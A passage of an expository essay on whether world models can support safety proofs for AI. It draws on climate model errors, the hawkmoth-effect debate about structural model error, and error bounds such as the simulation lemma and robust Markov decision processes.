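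The reason may have been an improvement in the models' clouds. Clouds over cold seas contain droplets that stay liquid below freezing, and the newer models have more of these droplets and less ice. When an icy cloud warms, liquid replaces some of its ice, which makes the cloud brighter and longer-lasting. A cloud that is already mostly liquid has less ice to lose, so it brightens less. Other researchers had found that one model matched observations better with more liquid in its clouds. Zelinka's team therefore considered two possibilities. The real climate might be more sensitive than scientists had thought, or the new clouds might have exposed errors in other feedbacks that the old clouds had been cancelling.

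The team also points out that models agree fairly well on how warming changes the conditions around clouds, such as sea temperature and the stability of the air, but differ much more on how clouds respond to those conditions. So the disagreement comes largely from the parameterizations, which estimate the clouds inside a box from its average state.

Evidence from outside the models suggested that the highest sensitivities were too high. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) explains that many of the models with these sensitivities reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) combined such evidence with studies of physical processes and judged that sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4°C.

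For its sixth assessment, the IPCC therefore stopped relying on the plain average of the models. It combined three studies that gave models more weight the better they matched observed warming with a simple climate model set to the IPCC's own best estimate of climate sensitivity. This gave 0.2 to 0.7°C less warming by 2100 than the plain average, depending on the emissions scenario, a large correction that nobody could have worked out by checking the equations of any one model.

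### A good record on global temperature

Climate models have predicted warming much better than the excess in CMIP6 might suggest. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections published from 1970 onwards with what happened afterwards. This is a stricter test than matching the past, because nobody could tune a model to temperatures that hadn't occurred yet.

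Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed rise in temperature. Most of the others had assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences. A projection is conditional, like a proof about a world model: if the gases increase by this much, the temperature will rise by that much. To test this link separately from the assumed amounts, Hausfather and colleagues compared the projected and observed warming per unit of added heating. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

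The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection. Its middle scenario gave about 54% more warming than occurred, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). The projection agrees with observations once the comparison allows for this, which is evidence for the physics in the model. But anyone who had used the projected temperature to design a sea wall would still have designed it for the wrong temperature, so for some users the count of ten, which doesn't make this allowance, is more relevant than the count of 14.

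The 17 projections are also not independent tests, since three are scenarios from the same Hansen model. "Consistent" means only that the difference between projection and observation was within the statistical uncertainty, which is wide for short periods. Some of the 1970s projections succeeded partly because their errors cancelled. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made the projected warming too high, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too low.

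Even so, most of the early projections were about right, and scientists made them when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that current models are probably getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for global average temperature, which depends mainly on how much energy enters and leaves the planet. The heat that winds and currents move from one region to another largely cancels out in the average, so a model can put a lot of heat in the wrong place without getting the average badly wrong.

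*Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 observed or simulated trends. It counts ten successes for the models, including Arctic warming and the rise in marine heatwaves. In seven more cases, the models got the direction right but had the wrong size or some other flaw. Six were clear failures and four were uncertain. Over the years, several apparent model failures turned out to be errors in the observations. For instance, early satellite records showed too little warming in the lower atmosphere, and better processing removed much of the conflict with the models.

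### A failure in the Pacific

The tropical Pacific is warm in the west and cooler in the east. Since 1979 the contrast has grown, because parts of the east have cooled while most of the world has warmed. Most model runs show the contrast shrinking instead.

Chance could explain some of this, because the Pacific has natural swings that last for decades. To test this, researchers run the same model many times from slightly different starting states and see whether any run resembles the observations. *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern* (Lin and Watanabe, 2026) examined 50 runs of a Japanese model, and practically none had a trend as strong as the observed one. *Tropical Pacific zonal SST gradient trends are outside the range of CMIP6* (Seager, Sugiura and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 sets of runs from CMIP6 models. None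 of the sets could match all the trends of 30 years or longer that ended in the last ten years. The size of the mismatch depends on the period, but chance alone looks like a poor explanation.

In February 2026, Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues reported in *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy* a simulation that did reproduce the cooling. Their model divided the ocean into boxes 5 km wide and the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide. Ocean boxes this small let the model directly calculate eddies, which are swirls tens of kilometres across that carry heat towards Antarctica. In the simulation, changes in these eddies and in the current around Antarctica cooled the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean. Winds carried the cooling north to the coasts of Chile and Peru, where more low cloud formed over the cooler water and reflected more sunlight, cooling the water further.

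This last step is too weak in most standard models. To test the effect of box size, Kang's team averaged their model's cloud feedback over boxes two degrees wide, or roughly 200 km, and the feedback in the region fell by 39%. Averaging had smoothed out strong local responses, much as the 80% average leaves out the cloudy sixth of the box.

But it was a single run, and even a detailed model can match observations for the wrong reasons. In *Assessing Earth's Energy Imbalance Trend in the Early 21st Century* (2026), Chen, Merlis and colleagues tested two high-resolution models against the growing imbalance between the energy that the Earth absorbs and the energy it loses. One run matched the observed trend, but only because large areas of open water that did not exist in reality appeared in the Antarctic sea ice.

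Smaller boxes don't always reduce the error, either. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of seven high-resolution models in which the Pacific error did not shrink consistently, possibly because some of the ocean boxes were still too large. In their own model, the link between sea temperature and cloud off South America remains 33% weaker than observed. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* describes the next task as finding which features of the model produce the improvement.

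Lin and Watanabe offer a rival explanation, arguing that models misrepresent how a warmer North Atlantic affects the Pacific. When they replaced the simulated pattern of this influence with the observed one, the chance of a trend as strong as the real one rose from zero to 3%. A second correction, for a suspected error within the Pacific itself, raised it to 14%. US CLIVAR's *Why tropical Pacific subsurface cooling doesn't surface in climate models* describes a third explanation, in which models fail to produce the right cooling below the surface. Reporting on its latest conference, CMIP (2026) links the failure to the false second rain band, which may block the influence of higher latitudes on the tropics. High-resolution models tend to have less of this error, but researchers have tested only a few so far. These explanations could all be partly right, so scientists can be confident that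 models contain an error without yet knowing which part to fix.

According to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific*, an eastern Pacific that fails to warm with the rest of the tropics tends to make East Africa and southwestern North America drier, and brings more tropical cyclones to the Atlantic. A model with the wrong Pacific trend will therefore tend to simulate rainfall incorrectly in both regions, even if its global temperature is right.

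### Adequate for what?

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker suggests asking whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose. She argues that it makes little sense to ask whether the model is true, because everyone who uses such a model knows it is false in some respect. Adequacy depends not only on how closely the model resembles the climate, but also on who is using it, by what method and in what circumstances. Evidence that a model is good for one purpose may be no evidence that it is good for another.

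The CMIP6 models with high climate sensitivity are a poor guide to the year in which the world will pass 2°C of warming, because they reach it too soon. But a researcher can still use them to study heatwaves at 2°C, by looking at each model when it reaches that level, whenever that is. Carbon Brief recommends this method for many questions about impacts, and adds that the same models are useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. Some errors, such as those in projections of drought in the American Southwest, have little to do with sensitivity. *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022), a letter to *Nature*, objects to setting these models aside.

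In guaranteed safe AI, the safety specification states the world model's purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a hypothetical climate agent that has to prove its plan would stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. If "stabilise" refers to the global average temperature, the record of past projections gives some reason to trust the model. Damage to ecosystems, however, depends on rainfall in particular places, and the same model may get even the direction of change in that rainfall wrong. The proof could therefore be about as trustworthy as climate science gets on temperature but close to worthless on ecosystems.

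An absolute guarantee also requires the model to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, at least in everything the specification depends on. A model that is usually close to the truth may be adequate for a forecaster, who can accept some misses, but it isn't enough for a proof. Climate models' successes on global temperature show that the models came close, but not that the climate can't do anything they exclude.

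### Can physics supply the world model?

The world models at Level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale would come with a proof that they follow soundly from the laws of physics. Errors in modeling clouds arise in the step from laws that hold at every point in the air to a model that stores one value for each grid box, so the obstacle to such a proof here is not an unknown law.

A proof would have to cover that step too. In the box with an average water content of 80%, conservation of water allows any cloudy fraction from zero to almost 80%. At the upper end, almost 80% of the box is barely saturated and the rest is dry. A sound model that used only the average would have to allow this whole range in every box at every time step. An error of one watt per square metre can change the global temperature by a degree, so such a model would allow almost any climate, and a verifier could prove very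 little with it.

Any meteorologist would rule out saturated air next to completely dry air, because they have watched the atmosphere. Once the modeller uses observations to narrow the range, the model rests on expert judgement as well as physical law. It may still be a good model, but nobody has derived it from physics, and the observations cover only the climate so far. Formulas that a machine learns from data have the same limitation.

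Smaller boxes would narrow the range but require far more computing. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples the number needed to cover the Earth and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows about eightfold. At that rate, going from 10 km to the 100 metres or so needed for ordinary fair-weather clouds would take about a million times as much computing. The droplets and ice crystals would still need parameterizations.

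Physics can sometimes supply a sound large-scale model, as it does for the gas in the bottle, whose small-scale details settle so quickly that a few averages are enough. Many engineered parts are similar, which helps explain why engineers can rely on simple equations for them. Anyone deriving a world model from physics should therefore check whether the details it leaves out also settle quickly.

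Even the reservoir proof depends on both kinds of physics. The reservoir's water balance follows from the conservation of water, but the proof also relies on inflow never exceeding 8 units a day. That limit depends on how hard it can rain upstream, and heavy rain often comes from clouds far smaller than a climate model's grid boxes.

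## Can a very small error in the equations ruin a probability forecast?

Modellers can reduce the errors in their clouds, but Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that in many systems even a tiny structural error can make a model's probabilities badly misleading. Erica Thompson had named this the *hawkmoth effect* in 2013, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Thompson and Smith write in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that a modeller can be "arbitrarily close to the correct equations" and still not be close to the correct results.

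The question matters for guaranteed safe AI because one kind of guarantee is an upper limit on a probability. If a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is below 1% according to the world model, but a tiny error in the model could mean the real chance is 50%, the proof gives very little assurance. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have argued in a series of papers that it is far too strong to claim that a very small error in the equations can ruin a probability forecast.

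### Small errors in the starting state

The butterfly effect concerns errors in the starting state, and the paper's example of fish in a pond shows how it works. Let *r* be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. Suppose that each week's density follows from the last by this rule:

next *r* = 4*r*(1 − *r*)

The number of fish almost quadruples in a week when there are few of them, and crashes when the pond is nearly full. A density of 0.3 becomes 0.84 after one week and about 0.54 after two.

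If the density at the start was really 0.301, not 0.300, the difference hardly matters for the first month. But by week 8 the density is 0.72 instead of 0.45, and by week 10 it is 0.62 instead of 0.04. Because the pond is chaotic, the error doubles every week on average and grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

Someone with the correct equation can still make good forecasts by using probabilities. They run the equation from many starting densities compatible with the measurement and count how many runs lead to each outcome. This set of runs is called an *ensemble*. If 30% of the runs have a density below 0.2 in week 8, the forecast gives that outcome a probability of 30%. The real pond obeys the same equation as the runs, so this probability is sound to act on, given what the forecaster knew at the start. The runs spread out as the weeks pass, and the forecast eventually becomes too vague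 to be much use, but it doesn't become misleading.

### The demon and the apprentices

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every law of nature and the exact state of the world, and can therefore calculate the future. Frigg and colleagues give this demon two apprentices, who can both calculate as well as the demon can. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation but has only imprecise measurements of the pond. The Freshman Apprentice has the same measurements and a slightly wrong equation, the rule above. The true equation is:

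next *r* = (1 − ε) · 4*r*(1 − *r*) + ε · (16/5) · (*r* − 2*r*³ + *r*⁴), with ε = 0.1

The true equation gives nearly the same density for next week as the Freshman's. If the Freshman's answer is *y*, the true density is *y* − 0.02*y*(1 − *y*), so the Freshman's answer is never more than 0.005 too high. The error is structural, because replacing the 4 in the Freshman's equation with another number would not make it match the true one. The table compares the effect of this error with that of a small error in the starting density.

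| Week | Freshman's equation from 0.300 | Freshman's equation from 0.301 | True equation from 0.300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.347 |

Frigg's team then gave both apprentices the same ensemble of 1,024 starting densities and divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins. The two forecasts overlapped well after two and four weeks, but almost not at all after eight. By then, the Senior's forecast still showed fairly well where the real density might be, while the Freshman's gave high probabilities to outcomes that did not happen and low probabilities to those that did.

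To check that this was not bad luck, the team repeated the comparison for 2,048 randomly chosen starting points. They measured the mismatch by relative entropy, the average of ln(*p*/*q*) weighted by *p*, where *p* is the Freshman's probability for a bin and *q* is the Senior's. It is 0 when two forecasts agree and could reach about 10.4 in this experiment. The first pair had scored 8.23 at week 8, and almost half of the others scored 7 or more. Only about a quarter of the Freshman's forecasts were in line with the Senior's.

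### Betting on the wrong equation

The Freshman next opens a casino that takes bets on which bin the density will be in four weeks later, when the two forecasts still look similar. The payout is the reciprocal of the Freshman's probability, so a bin given a 10% chance pays ten times the stake. The bet is fair if that probability is right. If the Freshman gives a bin 1% and the true chance is 5%, each £1 bet returns £5 on average.

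Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. One always bet a tenth of their money on bins to which the Freshman gave a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, another on bins between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. None of them knew more about the fish than the Freshman did. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money, and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then ran the game from 2,048 starting points, with £1 million in the casino each time. Most of the casinos failed within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40 rounds.

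The Freshman can save the casino by setting a minimum for every probability used to calculate the odds. With a minimum of 5%, only two gamblers still made money. With 10%, one did, and with 20%, none did. The right minimum would differ for another model, but a verifier that never assigned a probability below 20% couldn't certify that a disaster has at most a 1% chance of happening, which is the kind of guarantee people most want from a verifier.

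### Structural stability

The pond example doesn't show that other models behave the same way. Frigg and colleagues argue that many do, using *structural stability*, an idea that Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced in 1937. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its behaviour. More exactly, one can turn the paths of the original system into those of the changed one by stretching and squeezing the range of possible states.

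The Freshman's equation isn't structurally stable. Replacing the 4 with 3.9603 changes the answer for next week by at most 0.01. But from almost any start, the density under the new equation settles into a regular four-week cycle of about 0.50, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.15, whereas under the original it fluctuates irregularly forever.

Among systems that change smoothly in two dimensions, every unstable system has stable ones arbitrarily close to it. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that in higher dimensions, some systems have no stable ones nearby. Frigg's team concludes that modellers should assume their models are unstable until they can show otherwise. The team calls this an argument from plausibility and says there are "no rigorous proofs" that probability forecasts must then diverge.

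Smale's theorem is compatible with whole classes of climate models being stable. It also doesn't show that most systems are unstable in the everyday sense of "most", because, as Lam (2021) explains in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, there is no obvious way to measure what share of the infinite-dimensional space of all possible systems is unstable.

### Winsberg's reply

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that model error sometimes ruins a forecast sooner than chaos would, but they deny that the mathematics shows that this is common.

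Nabergall and colleagues mainly argue that a lack of structural stability is much weaker than the butterfly effect. In a chaotic system, as people usually understand the term, almost every nearby starting state leads to a different future, and the gap grows exponentially. A lack of structural stability means only that *some* system, arbitrarily close to the original, has a different pattern of behaviour. This doesn't determine how many nearby systems differ, how far their predictions diverge or how soon. Two systems can have different patterns in the very long run yet give nearly the same forecast for a century. Nabergall and colleagues also prove two theorems relevant to the dispute, and conclude that neither the pond example nor the work on structural stability supports a general hawkmoth effect.

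They are right that a bad perturbation is too easy to find. In a pond where the density never changes, the equation is next *r* = *r*. If we add 0.001 to the right-hand side, a density of 0.3 becomes 0.6 after 300 weeks. The model isn't chaotic and the error is five times smaller than the Freshman's, but the forecast still ends up useless. Almost any model will fail if we can choose the error freely. Such examples matter only if the model's actual errors are like that, and modellers usually know something about those errors. If the density in a pond has been steady for years, an ecologist can rule out a steady drift. Frigg's team created the Freshman's error by adding a term to a textbook equation. No ecologist had proposed the term, and the team didn't derive it from the biology of fish.

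Winsberg had also argued, with William Goodwin in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), that the case against climate models rests on a poor analogy between the example and climate projections. The Freshman forecasts what will happen from a particular starting state, whereas a climate projection concerns long-run averages under a given amount of greenhouse gas.

The pond example partly supports this. Frigg and colleagues found that the two forecasts became similar again at weeks 16 and 32, as both ensembles spread out towards the long-run pattern. But they warn that two similar equations can have different long-run patterns, and that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern while conditions keep changing. Model error certainly affects long projections through some mechanism. Lam cites research by Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton which found that, in projections of decade-average surface temperature,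 disagreement between models tends to outweigh natural variability further ahead.

The two sides also disagree about what the hawkmoth argument would imply if it were sound. Nabergall and colleagues point out that scientists need models to attribute warming to human activity, so an argument against nearly all nonlinear models would undermine that conclusion too. Frigg and colleagues say their argument casts no doubt on human-caused warming, because basic physics and observations also support that conclusion. The record of climate models is more persuasive than either argument. Since 1970, models with many structural errors have mostly given the right amount of warming for a given amount of heating, so such errors can't ruin every quantitative prediction.

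### Why the Freshman's forecast failed

The pond is a strange example of structural instability, because the Freshman's equation and the true one have the same pattern of behaviour. In both, the densities below one half spread over the entire range the following week, and so do the densities above one half. Every path of the real pond therefore has a matching path of the Freshman's equation that is above one half in exactly the same weeks and never differs from it by more than about 0.002. For instance, if it starts from 0.2996 instead of 0.3, the Freshman's equation stays within 0.01 of the real density for all eight weeks of the forecast.

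So the forecast failed because of ordinary chaos. The error in the equation had the same effect as starting with a density that was wrong by up to 0.002, and that error then doubled week after week. The Freshman could have done much better by widening the range of starting densities by 0.002 on each side, so that the ensemble included runs close to the real path. At least in this example, forecasters do have a remedy for model error comparable to using probabilities for an uncertain start, contrary to what Frigg's team claims.

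The remedy works only if the two equations match, and some equally small errors prevent a match. If the Freshman had used 3.9603 instead of 4, almost every run would have settled into the four-week cycle while the real pond kept fluctuating. A wider range of starting densities would not have fixed that.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities fit for decisions. The 2014 paper had said that the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model. The conditional claim is easier to defend, but applying it requires knowing whether a given model is unstable, and rigorous results of that kind are extremely hard to obtain for climate models. Even knowing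 that a model is unstable would not identify which forecasts fail. The pond forecast went wrong although the two equations matched, and a mismatch may take centuries to affect anything a user cares about.

Dethier reaches a similar conclusion from epistemology in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*. Chaos-like sensitivity to a model's structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for small errors to give wrong results. Dethier thinks this sensitivity is more useful for explaining failures that scientists already know about than for finding new ones.

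Lam notes that the two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that structural error is a real worry in some cases. Lam advises checking whether a particular prediction is *sufficiently* stable for its purpose, which seems right. Nobody has a general theorem that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct probabilities, or that it gives useless ones, so a modeller has to check the particular system, quantity and period. In the pond, halving the error in the equation adds roughly one week of good forecasts. A thousandfold improvement would add about ten weeks, which is enough for planning next month's fishing but not next year's.

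### What a verifier can still prove about the pond

A verifier that had only the Freshman's equation could still prove some facts about the real pond, such as "whenever the density is above 0.9, it is below 0.4 a week later". By the Freshman's equation, a density above 0.9 falls to less than 0.36 in a week. The true density then differs from the Freshman's answer by at most 0.005, so it is also below 0.4. This guarantee holds for every week, even though the Freshman can't forecast week 10, because the verifier checks a single step from every possible state and so errors don't accumulate.

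Frigg and colleagues accept a simpler version of this. They write that one can reliably predict that the density will stay between 0 and 1, but that problems start when predictions place it in a narrow range at a particular time, or give probabilities for that. Their real-world target was UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that included daily weather series at 5 km resolution and a forecast for the hottest day in central London in 2080.

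A coarse specification can still depend on the details. "The density is above 0.1 in week 10" is either true or false, but from a starting density of 0.3, the Freshman's equation gives 0.04 and the true equation gives 0.35. From other starting densities, the Freshman's equation wrongly predicts a density above 0.1, and a verifier would approve a plan that fails. A limit such as "stay below this level" is robust only if the worst case in the model leaves enough margin for the model's error throughout the period the proof covers.

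The reservoir in the first proof has this kind of margin. Errors in its water balance add up without compounding. If the outlet releases 0.1 units a day less than the model assumes, the level after ten days is 1 unit higher than the model predicts, which is within the proof's margin of 10 units. The proof also doesn't need probabilities for the rain, because it covers every inflow up to the ceiling.

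It would be different if the operators wanted to release less water and asked the verifier to show that the chance of an overflow was below 1%. The verifier would need the probability of each pattern of rain over the ten days, which would have to come from a weather model with structural errors. Heavy storms would be among the least likely outcomes in that model, and the Freshman's casino lost most of its money by paying long odds on outcomes that looked unlikely in its model.

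## How can a proof allow for a known margin of model error?

The proof about the pond still held despite an error in the equation because it left a gap wider than the error. Most methods for verifying systems with imperfect models also work this way. Someone supplies a limit on the model's error, and the verifier proves that the system stays safe even if the error is as bad as the limit allows. Finding a true limit is a separate problem, and often a harder one. But given a limit, we can work out how much error a proof can tolerate and what we give up for that tolerance.

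### Shorter plans tolerate more error

Suppose the real inflow to the reservoir can exceed the model's ceiling of 8 by up to *d* units a day. With 5 units released each day, the level can then rise by 3 + *d* a day. The reservoir has 40 units of free room, so it is safe for *n* days if

*n*(3 + *d*) ≤ 40

| Days the proof covers | Largest tolerable *d* | Highest inflow the plan can survive |
|---|---|---|
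| 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 8.08 |
| 14 | none | the plan can fail even if the model is right |

A proof covering five days holds even if the river can bring 13 units a day, whereas a proof covering 13 days fails if the assumed ceiling on daily inflow is 1% too low. Shortening the plan therefore lets the guarantee tolerate more error in the same model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* suggests using the measured error of an agent's model to automatically limit how far ahead the agent may plan.

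A series of short proofs works only if each one also shows that the system will end in a state from which it can still be kept safe. The operators could run the plan for five days, measure the level and ask for a new proof, but five days of the worst inflow would fill the reservoir, and no plan that releases 5 units a day could then be proved safe.

### A small chance of error at every step

Sometimes nobody can put a firm limit on the error, but the model is usually right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for *n* steps, then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

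(1 − *e*)ⁿ

In the reservoir, the model is wrong on any day when inflow exceeds 8. If the chance of this is at most 1% a day, the ten-day plan is safe with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The formula is conservative in one respect, because it counts every error as an overflow, even though a single day with an inflow of 9 would not cause one.

But multiplying the probabilities requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most *e* *given that no error has happened yet*, a condition the paper doesn't state. Suppose a dam upstream flushes out its sediment on one unannounced day in every ten-day period, sending down far more than 8 units. Each day has a 10% chance of being the flush day, so the formula gives a 35% chance of getting through all ten days without a flush. The real chance is zero, because if the first nine days pass without a flush, it is certain to come on the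 tenth.

Without the condition, the best general bound is 1 − *ne*. It holds however the errors are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of their individual chances. For the flushed reservoir it gives 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, which is correct.

The two bounds differ a lot when errors are common but hardly at all when they are rare. To guarantee 99.9% safety over 1,000 steps, *e* can be at most about one in a million under either bound. This is demanding, since a controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes.

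Doubt about *e* itself matters even more. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure that *e* is one in a million but think there is a 5% chance that it is really 1%. In the bad case, the chance of 1,000 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.949

Even if the model were perfect in the good case, the total would only reach about 95%. To promise 99.9%, the engineers would have to be at least 99.9% sure that *e* is as small as they think. Past a certain point, making the model more accurate barely raises the guarantee, and raising it further requires better evidence for the error bound.

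The formula also suits only models that are exactly right most of the time and occasionally wrong. The Freshman's equation is slightly wrong nearly every week, so *e* is close to 1 and the formula guarantees almost nothing. We can fix this by first widening the model so that it predicts only that next week's density will be within 0.005 of the equation's answer. The widened model is never wrong, and the verifier can work with that range.

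### How errors grow with the horizon

In reinforcement learning, an AI learns from numerical rewards for the results of its actions. If it plans with an imperfect model, the total reward it predicts may be wrong. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper limit on this error.

The lemma is about *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a list of probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. Let *e* now stand for the largest share of probability that the model can assign to the wrong next states in one step. If the model gives dry, normal and flood conditions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the true figures are 55%, 30% and 15%, then the model has assigned 5% to dry conditions that should have gone to flood.

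Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the model gets the rewards themselves right. Then for any fixed policy, the predicted and real total rewards over *H* steps differ by at most

*e* × *H*(*H* − 1)/2

After one step, up to *e* of the probability is in the wrong place, after two steps up to 2*e*, and so on. At each step, this can lower the expected reward by at most one unit per unit of misplaced probability, so the total error is at most 0 + *e* + 2*e* + … + (*H* − 1)*e*, which is the formula above. This bound grows with the square of the horizon because an early error affects all later rewards.

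Researchers often use a version with no final step, in which each reward's weight is γ times the previous one's, with γ slightly below 1. The limit on the error is then γ*e*/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this is 9,900 times *e*. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the growth as quadratic in the "effective horizon" 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the lemma is far too pessimistic over long horizons. It adds *e* to the bound on misplaced probability at every step, so the bound eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and real probabilities. At least a fraction 1 − *e* of the overlap remains after each step, so the overlap is at least (1 − *e*)ᵗ after *t* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same expression.

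The table applies both bounds to a policy for supplying a town with water. The reward is 1 for each day the town has enough, and the model puts up to 0.1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes each day.

| Days | Largest error by the original lemma | Largest error by Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 days | 0.04 days |
| 100 | 5.0 days | 4.8 days |
| 1,000 | 500 days | 368 days |
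| 10,000 | 50,000 days | 9,000 days |

The original lemma's last figure is useless, since the town can't be short of water for 50,000 days out of 10,000. The newer bound is better but still allows the prediction to be almost entirely wrong. Lobel and Parr show that nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the system, because the error equals the bound in one simple case. That case compares a system that stays in a good state forever with one that has a small chance at each step of falling into a bad state it can never leave. A model that treats a dam as unbreakable could be wrong in this way. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from training models differently rather than from analyzing their errors more cleverly.

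Many safety specifications concern a single event, such as an overflow at any time in the next *H* days. The possible error grows more slowly for these specifications. The predicted probability is wrong by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ, which is roughly *He* when *He* is small. If the verifier calculates a 0.5% chance of overflow in ten days and *e* is 0.1%, the real chance is at most about 1.5%.

The lemma needs the largest error over every state and action, which the *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes as hard to assess in practice. It also measures error by how much the predicted and true outcomes overlap, not by how far apart they are. The Freshman's equation predicts one exact density, and the true equation gives another, at most 0.005 away. Two different points don't overlap, so *e* is 100% and the lemma gives no protection.

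In real ponds, births and deaths are partly random. Suppose this randomness spreads next week's density evenly over a range 0.2 wide, and the Freshman knows this. Shifting the range by 0.005 misplaces only 2.5% of the probability, so after eight weeks the Freshman's forecast would still overlap the correct one by at least 82%. In the original example, without this randomness, the two forecasts barely overlapped by then. Randomness makes both forecasts less precise, but it can also reduce the effect of a small structural error on a probability forecast.

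### Calculating the worst case for a particular system

The simulation lemma gives a bound that must hold for every system it applies to, including the worst. A verifier can usually prove a stronger guarantee by calculating the worst case for the specific system it is checking.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues survey the standard way to allow for a known margin of model error in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). In a *robust MDP*, each state and action has a set of possible probability distributions for the next state, instead of just one. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a world model has the same form. The simplest kind of robust MDP is an *interval MDP*, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability.

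For each action the controller chooses, the calculation uses the distribution in the set that is worst for the controller. If the plan is safe enough under these worst-case distributions, it is safe enough for every distribution in the set, including the real one if the set contains it.

Suppose the reservoir is at a normal level today. The table shows the limits for tomorrow.

| Tomorrow's level | Limits | Best estimate | Opponent's choice |
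|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80–95% | 89% | 83% |
| High | 5–15% | 10% | 15% |
| Overflow | 0–2% | 1% | 2% |

To find the opponent's choice, the verifier first assigns each outcome the lower limit of its probability. These limits add up to 85%. The verifier then distributes the remaining 15%, starting with the worst outcome. Overflow gets 2%, high gets another 10%, and normal gets the last 3%. Suppose that when the level is high, the chance of an overflow the next day is 5% by the best estimate and 10% at worst. The chance of an overflow within two days is then 2.4% by the best estimate and 5.2% at worst.

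For longer plans, the verifier works backwards from the last step. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the guaranteed probability of staying safe for *k* more steps from state *s*. Then

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ min over allowed distributions *p* of Σ *p*(*s′*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s′*) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next state *s′*, and *V*₀ is 1 for safe states. An overflow always has the value 0.

A robust MDP can also use the simulation lemma's measure of error, by limiting how much probability can be misplaced in each distribution. The opponent then moves that much probability from the best outcomes to the worst. The resulting bound can't be worse than the lemma's, and it is often much better, because most systems are less fragile than the dam that the model wrongly treats as unbreakable.

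The opponent can usually combine conditions that could not occur together in reality. The soil upstream may be either clay or sand, and it stays the same from day to day, but the opponent can use clay on one day and sand on the next. The proof is still valid, but it is too pessimistic. Suilen and colleagues explain that accounting for such links between states makes the calculation NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for all large models.

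### A controller with a proved success rate

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that builds interval MDPs from simulated data and uses them to design controllers. One test was MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb a hill.

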